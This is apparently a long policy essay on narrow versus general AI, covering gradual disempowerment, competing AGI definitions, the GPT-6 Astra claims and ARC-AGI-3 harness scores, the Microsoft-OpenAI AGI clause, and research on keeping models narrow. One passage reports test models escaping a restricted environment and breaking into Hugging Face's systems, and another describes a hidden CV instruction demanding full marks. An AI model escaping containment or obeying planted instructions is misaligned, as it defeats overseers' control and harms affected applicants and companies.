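If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone cooperates is about 0.6% for 100 people, 36% for 20, and 77% for five. Real refusals are not independent, because people are braver when their colleagues also refuse, and one refusal may not be enough to stop a plan. Still, the calculation shows why reducing the number of helpers could matter even if every remaining helper is as honest as before.

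Narrow systems could do much of the administrative work of repression. They can match faces in a crowd to identity records, filter messages, flag people who donated to an opposition party and freeze their accounts. These are bounded digital tasks that don't require a system to choose its own goals.

However, someone still has to go to the flagged person's home and make the arrest. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. These people can refuse orders, and a government cannot mistreat them or their families too badly without risking a revolt. Replacing them would take machines that can use force in unfamiliar places against people trying to outwit them. Those machines would need considerable autonomy.

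Narrow systems are probably more useful for keeping power than for seizing it. An established government already has police, databases and legal authority, and much of what it needs to automate is routine. People planning a coup face an unusual, fast-changing situation and usually lack access to the state's systems. In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought published a detailed warning about coups that use AI. It focused mainly on systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, rather than on narrow tools.

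A government can also make its systems harder to misuse. The payment system could require approval from officials in separate departments before it freezes more than, say, 50 accounts in a day, and send a record of every freeze to the courts. The government would then need some officials to cooperate again, without bringing back all 40,000. These rules would have to be in place beforehand, because a government that intends to abuse the system will not add them.

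### Laws, customers and earlier machines

One objection to these arguments is that laws and elections still bind the people who own and use AI. A court can order a ministry to stop using a system, and voters can remove the minister. Kulveit and colleagues reply that democratic processes could survive in form while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

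They also warn that using the state to fix the economy could weaken people's control over the state. If citizens lived on payments funded by taxes on AI profits, they would depend on the government, but the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. This is a serious problem for a country where few people work, but less so for one where each ministry uses 300 narrow tools and 10 million people pay taxes.

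Competition may also protect people, since companies make money by selling what customers want. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this works at present. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the US economy, and most of them can spend because they earn wages. If AI took over most labour, companies would have more reason to serve whoever still had money, including other automated companies. Competition protects customers as long as people earn wages, but it offers less protection to job applicants and welfare claimants, who do not choose or buy the software.

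History also seems to support the sceptics. Mechanical looms, washing machines and calculators replaced much human work, and people in many countries gained political rights during the same period. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work.

That reply defends the argument about general AI, but it also suggests that narrow systems resemble earlier machines. The comparison is not exact because narrow software, unlike a loom, can now decide claims and rank applicants, so it can replace some of the people who exercised discretion inside institutions.

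### Do the arguments assume AGI?

Several versions of the argument assume something very close to AGI. In one scenario in Critch and Tsimerman (2025), *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots quickly overtake people in almost all the valuable work that other AI has not already taken over. Most people lose their economic importance, and then their political power. The title of *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places the problem after AGI. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a sudden jump in capabilities, but the gradual path it describes still ends with AI replacing people almost entirely.

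A defender could reply that losing influence is a matter of degree. If narrow systems did three quarters of a ministry's tasks, its staff would lose much of their ability to refuse orders, whatever happened in the rest of the economy. This is a good reply for particular institutions, but it doesn't show that a whole society would lose control, because the ministry's staff would still have influence as voters, taxpayers and workers elsewhere.

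Another possible reply is that slow progress so far does not guarantee slow progress later. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms can employ people, machines or both. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. Under others, an industry splits into firms with only people and firms with only machines, and a small improvement in AI can then put all the human-only firms out of business at once. The result is theoretical, and nobody yet knows which conditions will apply to which industries. But because the change could be sudden, a government shouldn't wait for employment to fall before deciding which skills it needs to keep.

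Jedlička objects that in the gradual scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only ever makes the risks worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful organised resistance. He thinks people's expectations about AI could cause major social conflict even before very advanced systems exist.

This criticism is slightly too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect growing pressure to evade these rules among companies and countries that give up a lot of value by following them. Jedlička is right that the outcome is uncertain. Narrow systems are also easier to oppose, because they spread one task at a time and a union or court can challenge each one separately.

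### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence on these arguments. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) brings together data on AI adoption, investment, robots and electricity demand. It finds that firms are adopting AI faster and that investment is large and concentrated. It does not find that AI is eliminating work, and interprets the evidence on jobs as showing a new division of labour in which people keep responsibility for goals, exceptions and overrides. The data do not show whether people in those roles can actually change what their institutions do.

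In a study published in 2026, Anthropic researchers examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. Even a problem this rare can affect many people when a product is so widely used. But the study covered individuals talking to a general-purpose model, so it provides little evidence about whether a welfare agency run on narrow systems still responds to the public.

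Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. Legislative complexity is a weak measure by itself, because tax codes were already very hard to understand long before AI.

A government that automated benefits region by region could run a more direct test. Researchers could compare how long each region took to correct a faulty rule after the first complaints, and how often it changed a policy after losing an appeal. They could also ask staff in each region to process a sample of claims by hand each year. If the automated regions corrected mistakes more slowly, or their staff could no longer process claims by hand, the government would have evidence of lost control while it could still hire and train replacements.

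## Where does AGI begin, and what depends on the answer?

Most arguments that a society could lose control of its institutions assume AI that is close to AGI, so it matters whether AGI already exists. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested that it did. He ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model, by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

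Neither of them defined AGI. Astra meets some of the definitions in use but not others, and the same would be true of a large enough collection of narrow systems.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman told reporters that he thought "we're there" but left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and he accepted that this had not happened.

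Huang had already claimed in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called building such a business a very unusual test of AGI. Huang did not mention the test when he repeated the claim in September, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. According to TechSpot, he had also told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone because AI was already productive and profitable.

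Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. He also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the claim, since Nvidia sells the chips that Astra runs on. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

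The AGI Society, which organises research conferences on the subject, assessed both claims a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It found that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with many of the tests they have proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of AI agents. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed tests. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models.

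The Society also declined to credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids move. A different, unreleased OpenAI model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The Society reasoned that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. For the same reason, a firm's 300 narrow tools would not count as AGI, however much work they did between them.

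### What the definitions test

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains that the term "AGI" came into use in the early 2000s to distinguish a broader ambition from narrow AI. Since then, people have defined AGI by the work a system does, its breadth and skill, how closely its abilities match a person's, how well it learns, and its effects on the world.

Two cases help to compare these definitions. One is Astra. The other is a country whose organisations use narrow services that together do 90% of all digital tasks, while staff plan the work and do the rest.

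OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The collection does not meet this definition because its services are not autonomous. It might not do "most" work either, since much valuable work is physical. If digital tasks make up half of all work by value, doing 90% of them covers only 45% of the total. Digital tasks would have to make up about 56% for the collection to reach half at that rate, and it would also have to do them better than people.

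But OpenAI has also defined AGI in other ways. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that can perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This definition doesn't require autonomy or physical work, so the collection of services could meet it if the services are good enough and someone counts them as one system. The Next Web gives a third definition, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

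Astra is much more autonomous than the collection, but it is harder to show that it outperforms people at most work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd proposes a practical reading of the charter, in which an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He thought this was clearly untrue when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model. The policy writer Dean Ball read the definition more generously and argued that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met it. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejected that claim.

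Astra is stronger than either of those models, but it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, so employers would probably still need people for many jobs. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One anecdote about an older model is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model can complete a task without replacing the person who would have done it.

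Morris and colleagues' "levels of AGI" grade breadth and skill separately, so a system can be called general without being very good. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general although they could barely write. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI therefore arrived with language models, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023.

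On that view Astra is general, and an assessor only has to decide its level of skill. A single level would be misleading, because today's models are superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. The same collection of services is narrow if the assessor grades each one separately and broad if the assessor grades them all together.

Another approach compares AI with a person ability by ability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AGI must equal or exceed a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill in using them. The collection does badly by this standard because its tools can perform many tasks without having an adult's range of abilities. An invoice matcher and a rent-pricing tool could both work perfectly without either being able to follow the plot of a film. It is unclear whether Astra meets the standard, because it would need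 to be tested on each ability.

Marcus and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Halperin thinks today's models are astounding but "absolutely" fail this standard. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults could write.

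### ARC Prize's two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition puts more weight on how a system learns than on what it can already do. The Foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan a sequence of moves. The Foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

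The collection would fail almost completely, because nobody built any of its services for these games. Drexler's version also includes services that build whatever service is missing. It might eventually play every game, but a fair measure of efficiency would have to count the development work as part of the learning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and manages what it remembers.

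Under the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but it carries forward only the notes it writes. It is like a chess player who has to leave the room after each move and can take only her notebook, so she loses anything she worked out but didn't write down.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

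ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had already found a large effect of this kind with its previous model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

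The Standard harness is the better way to compare models from different companies. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with it, and many reports mixed the two set-ups by comparing that score with the 99.9% Astra achieved with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so. The adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, who do not forget their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

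With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It had surpassed people by the Foundation's own measure of efficiency, but the Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the Foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and most of those skills are much messier.

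It is also unclear what should count as learning. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in a new game, but not what a model learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser quotes, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. A person who solves an unfamiliar game has also had years of experience, but has read far less text.

The two scores matter to anyone who wants to use the term AGI in a law or contract. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates" the test with 99.9%, but the model achieved that score only as part of a larger system. Nvidia took a rival model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to completing every level by building a different harness around it. If a rule set the threshold for AGI at 90%, the same model could fall above or below it, depending on software that another company had added.

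Some people respond that models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right surrounding software. Todd replies that building that software is a large part of the challenge, so a model without it is not yet AGI. His argument applies less clearly to ARC-AGI-3, because any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, but nobody has built an equivalent for most office jobs.

In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. Astra wrote a navigation program for a maze-like game, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. This resembles Drexler's services that build other services, except that one general model decided which tools to make.

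### Effects on the world

A definition can also be based only on a system's effects. The researchers Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for AI that brings lasting, hard-to-reverse change, and they distinguish levels by how much of society the change affects. Even change confined to one area can count at the lowest level.

The collection of narrow services has its strongest claim to being AGI under this kind of definition. If those services did 90% of a country's digital tasks, office work would change enormously, and the state could depend less on its own officials. Astra is harder to judge because its effects depend on how many organisations adopt it, what they connect it to and which decisions they hand over to it, none of which was settled when OpenAI released it.

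Halperin suggests looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by roughly one point. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, real rates should rise by about eight points. In a survey he helped to run, most groups expected AI to add only about half a point to growth, which would raise real rates by about half a point.

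Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on AI infrastructure. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed. The fall could also reflect other worries, since people buy government bonds when they expect trouble. Interest rates would not help us tell Astra from the collection, because narrow services that raised growth would raise rates too.

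### Where the verdicts split

| What the definition tests | Narrow services that do 90% of digital tasks | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Work done** | Not AGI under the charter. Possibly AGI under the wording about cognitive tasks. | Probably not yet |
| **Breadth and skill** | Narrow one by one, broad as a group | General, with very uneven skill |
| **Human cognitive profile** | Not AGI | Not established |
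| **Learning in new settings** | Not AGI | Better than most people at ARC Prize's games with the adapter, but not shown for all skills |
| **Effects on the world** | Probably transformative | Too early to tell |

The collection does well under definitions of AGI based on results, and badly under those based on what one system can do with an unfamiliar problem. For Astra, the reverse is nearly true. A country could therefore experience much of the economic change that people associate with AGI without a system that most researchers would call AGI. It could also have a system that meets several definitions and see little change for some time.

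The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the idea of general intelligence is itself the problem. She compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and argues that richer concepts can better explain what it is meant to explain. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) agrees with much of her argument but argues that she misses the economic sense of the term. Both positions fit the table. Its five kinds of definition do not seem to measure the same thing, and the collection is most likely to count as AGI under the two that concern work and economic effects.

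### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For years, a large commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on where AGI begins. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's technology, but would lose its commercial rights to it if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) describes what happened to this condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

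In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's public definition of AGI was in its charter, which gives no way to measure "outperform" or "most". OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reported in 2025 that this caused tension because Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

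In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement made the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show how general a system's abilities are. A narrow system that chose which adverts people see could in principle make $100 billion in profit and so count as AGI, while a system that could do any job but cost more to run than it earned would not. The wording also left room for argument, since a system might be able to generate the profits years before it did so.

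In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

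Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed, but they removed the condition two months later. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total.

OpenAI and Microsoft may have dropped the condition as part of a wider bargain, rather than mainly because AGI is hard to define. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the negotiations began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft worried that this would break their existing contract.

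Still, the history shows why valuable rights shouldn't depend on a disputed term. If a developer owed its partner $3 billion a year until it reached AGI, declaring AGI two years early would save the developer $6 billion, even if its models were no better than before. The partner would have just as strong a reason to insist that AGI was still two years away.

An independent panel removes this conflict of interest but does not settle which definition to use. If a panel had voted on Astra in September 2026, a member who cared most about work done would probably have voted no, and one who cared most about breadth would have voted yes. The result could have depended on who chose the members. Dates and capped payments left the companies much less to argue about.

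By the time Astra came out, OpenAI could call it AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights. When asked at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concludes that "AGI" had become a marketing term.

No regulator's approval depended on the claim either. The US government could examine Astra before its release only because OpenAI let it. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models since August 2026, but The Next Web points out that it can do so only once a model is on the market.

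### Is AGI a useful threshold for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb clearly worked once it had exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. They think AGI will have no such clear starting point, because no particular level of ability has special significance. They also think its effects will not be immediate, because a new technology affects the economy only as organisations adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computers.

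They also distinguish capability from power. A model may be capable of a task but lack the access it needs to do it. People who define AGI usually care about its consequences, which depend largely on where and how people use it, but they have to define it by the system's own properties. On this view, people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

Brockman's announcement supports part of this argument, because it had no legal or contractual consequences. But the argument works less well for dangers that do not depend on adoption. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models that were still in testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A claims triage tool could not have done this, because it cannot look for a way out of its environment or plan an attack.

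People who worry about general, autonomous systems therefore have good reason to want a line somewhere, even a rough one. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area, which a driver setting out from Chicago can head for without knowing exactly where it begins. Toner similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", a concept that was useful while AI was still far from it. Once the driver has reached San Francisco, though, she needs a specific address.

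OpenAI used a more exact line than "AGI" when it responded to Astra's hacking ability. A model reaches the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After finding that Astra could reach that threshold, OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests, and nobody had to agree on whether Astra was AGI. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold and applied it to its own product, so the case supports using precise thresholds but not leaving companies to enforce them.

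A threshold can also come too late. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will arrive only after the developments people should be watching for. It also considers a "point of no return", after which people could no longer do much to reduce the risk, but warns that they might lose that ability gradually. A law that took effect only after either event would probably be useless.

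Precise thresholds also have a weakness, because someone has to think of each danger in advance. A regulator that tests models for hacking and biological weapons may miss one that is unusually good at manipulating financial markets. Breadth and autonomy are rough signs that a system could do harm nobody has tested for. They are more useful for deciding which systems to examine closely than for deciding what a company must then do. Some proposals go further, such as Anthony Aguirre's plan to restrict systems that are highly general, autonomous and intelligent at once.

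### Does AGI distract from present systems?

Other critics think the idea of AGI does damage even if nobody writes it into law. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, regards it as a myth that distorts policy on the computing systems people already use. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that companies and investors define the term to suit their interests. In their view, promises of future abundance help the industry obtain public money and avoid responsibility for what its products do now.

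Their most concrete example is the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They think promises of AGI helped motivate it. The moratorium could have blocked state rules on hiring and insurance software if the Senate had not dropped it. People rejected by these narrow systems would then have lost protection partly because legislators were thinking about AGI.

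Part of Hanna and Bender's case looks weaker than when they wrote it. They describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas accepts that description of the training but argues that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Astra's results in mathematics and unfamiliar games are hard to explain if word prediction leads to only one skill. Progress in AI does not answer the separate question of whether companies use the promise of AGI to escape regulation.

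The evidence on whether attention to AGI crowds out other concerns is mixed. The EU and California both have rules for the most capable models and for uses such as hiring, so legislators can evidently deal with more than one kind of AI at a time. But enforcing a law takes much more staff time than passing it, and a legislature can pass both kinds of rules without funding enough inspectors to enforce either.

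### What the line changes for narrow systems

Whether Astra is AGI has almost no effect today on which rules apply to a narrow tool. Capability-based laws mostly use proxies such as training compute, and use-based rules apply regardless of how general a system is. Brockman's announcement, for example, did not change the legal duties attached to an employer's CV ranker.

That could change if legislators made AGI a legal category. A law that used the charter's definition would leave out the entire collection of services, even if they made most of a state's routine decisions, because none of them is highly autonomous. The vendor of a more general product might also avoid the law by having a person approve each step. These gaps would do little harm if the law added to the rules on hiring, credit and benefits, but a great deal if a national government offered strict controls on AGI in return for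 abolishing local rules on everything else.

The wording of a law is easier to protect than the staff time needed to enforce it. If an agency has 30 specialists checking hiring and claims software, and alarming headlines lead it to move 20 of them to frontier models, its capacity for those checks falls by two thirds even though no rule has changed. The frontier work may well be urgent, but people affected by narrow tools seldom know enough to complain, so the agency would see little sign that anything had gone wrong. A separate budget for use-based enforcement would at least make the trade-off visible.

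Companies can also choose whichever label suits their audience. In the week that Brockman announced the AGI era, OpenAI's launch post concentrated on practical uses. Stratechery's interviewer suggested the company was presenting AI as a tool, and Brockman said OpenAI had thought carefully about whether to describe its models as tools or as people. A vendor that builds a hiring product on Astra can likewise advertise the power of AGI to employers and tell regulators it sells a simple tool to support recruiters' decisions, neither of which shows how often the product wrongly rejects applicants.

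In Europe, calling a product AGI could have legal consequences even though no one has settled where AGI begins. Under the AI Act, a product's intended purpose depends on how the vendor presents it, so advertising an "AGI for your whole business" could subject the product to the same duties as an ordinary CV-ranking tool.

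## Can AI systems be kept narrow, and should policy prefer them?

A vendor can build a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, or train a small model that only ranks CVs. Some researchers think public bodies should choose the small model whenever it is good enough, and others want laws to push the whole industry towards more limited systems. Either policy would work only if developers can build narrow systems that perform well and stay narrow.

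### Why a fixed task is easier to check

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) make the case for narrow systems in policing. The usual questions in official guidance are whether an AI system is accurate, unbiased and explainable, and who is accountable for it. Relins and Birks argue that the standard ways of answering these questions work only if someone has fixed the task in advance. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and they rely on earlier research rather than their own tests.

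| | Tool trained for one task | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Developers define a correct answer before training, so they can count errors. | A written summary can mislead through emphasis or omission, and there is no agreed standard for judging it. |
| **Bias** | An auditor can compare error rates between groups. | Bias can lie in the wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another. |
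| **Explanation** | Testers can vary one input at a time and see how the score changes. | The model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. |
| **Accountability** | The tool supplies a score, and a person clearly makes the decision. | The model does the analysis a person would have done, so checking it properly means repeating the work. |

Relins and Birks recommend a rule they call technological parsimony. An agency should prefer a narrow tool to a general-purpose model if the tool can solve the problem and the agency has the data, methods and expertise to build it. If not, the agency should record why. They expect narrow tools will often be impractical. They would also pause the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks, and have an independent regulator decide when the evidence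 is good enough.

They would classify a product by the model it uses, however the product is packaged. A crime-triage system would count as general-purpose even if a general model only extracted details from victims' reports and a small, purpose-built model did the scoring. They reason that a mistake in the extracted details carries through to the score.

This rule seems too strict for some products. Suppose a general model reads CVs, and the software around it accepts only a score from 0 to 100. Testers can compare the scores with recruiters' judgements, work out error rates for each ethnic group, and change one detail of a CV to see whether its score changes. They could run much the same tests on a small model.

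The general model still brings extra risks. An applicant could hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to award full marks, and the model might do so. A small scoring model cannot follow written instructions, though keywords might fool it. The developer of the general model may also release a new version that behaves differently. Narrow packaging helps a good deal when the output is a score, but much less when it is a ten-page intelligence assessment.

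### Limiting autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Anthony Aguirre favours limited systems for a different reason: people might lose control of more powerful ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", meaning controllable AI in which at least one of these properties is absent or limited. His examples include a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and the Go program AlphaGo.

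His plan has four main parts:

- **Reporting.** Developers would report how much computing they use to train and run large models.
- **Caps.** Governments would limit the total computing behind any model's output, starting at 10^27 calculations, and limit its speed to 10^20 calculations per second.
- **Liability.** Companies behind a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had not been careless. An injured person could recover the full amount from any one of them.
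- **Licences.** Developers would need stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems, and for the most capable they would need it before development began.

A developer could qualify for a safe harbour, an exemption from the stricter liability, by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable for some other reason. In March 2025, the cap of 10^27 calculations was higher than the computing used to train any existing AI system. The cap is about 170 million times the 6 × 10^18 calculations that a small CV-ranking model might need, so a vendor of narrow hiring software would remain far below it.

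The plan would give companies a strong reason to build limited systems, but it would do little for people those systems harm. A hiring tool would qualify for the safe harbour, and a rejected applicant would still have to show that someone was at fault or had broken an existing law. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw and warns about fraud, manipulation, job losses and automation in areas such as the courts, where he would apply and extend existing law.

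Aguirre would also let people combine tools into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, as in comprehensive AI services, if people can understand and control it. Safety would then depend on the controls over the whole system. For any part that acts autonomously, he wants a numerical guarantee and a reason to believe it, such as a probability of failure backed by a mathematical proof. Such proofs are currently feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

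He also accepts that the three properties are hard to separate. Greatly improving one tends to increase the others, and a very general and capable model may be easy to turn into an agent.

### Training a narrow model from scratch

The best AI systems for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, investigated whether a model sometimes needs broad training to learn a narrow skill.

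Small neural networks were trained on strings of ones and zeros. Each string had 64 digits, plus a few more that indicated which task to do. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether four specific positions contained an odd or even number of ones, and it had to learn from examples which positions mattered. In the composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions from the simple tasks together.

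If the four groups of positions contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the answers to the simple tasks are odd, even, odd and even. Two odd groups make an even total, so the answer to the composite task is even. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine their four answers, while a network trained only on the composite task has to find all 16 positions at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

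Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of simple and composite examples, and 27 of them learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite task alone learned it within that limit. Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were composite, so a lack of practice on the composite task does not explain the failure.

This could partly explain why general models do so well at specialised work. A model that checks contracts may first need to learn ordinary language, arithmetic and something about how businesses operate. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how common such strong effects are in practice. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Aguirre uses the same example to make nearly the opposite point, arguing that a car needs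 extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving is nominally one task.

The experiment is therefore a reason to expect difficulty with narrow tasks that build on many simpler skills. It is much less of a worry for a bank scoring card payments from a few dozen columns of data.

### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model and then remove the unneeded skills. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons (the small computing units that make up a network). Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two separate composite tasks, aiming to keep only one.

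They used a method called pruning:

1. Switch off each neuron in turn and measure how much worse the network does on the wanted task.
2. Remove the neurons that make the least difference.
3. Train the network briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage.

The two skills often shared neurons. Even after the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often restored some of the unwanted one. The result depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks the unwanted skill disappeared completely.

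They got better results by adding a penalty before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted task, this time to minimise:

error on the wanted task + *λ* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … )

Here *s* is the size of one neuron's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that does not help with the wanted task adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks its weights towards zero. After this step the researchers could remove more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

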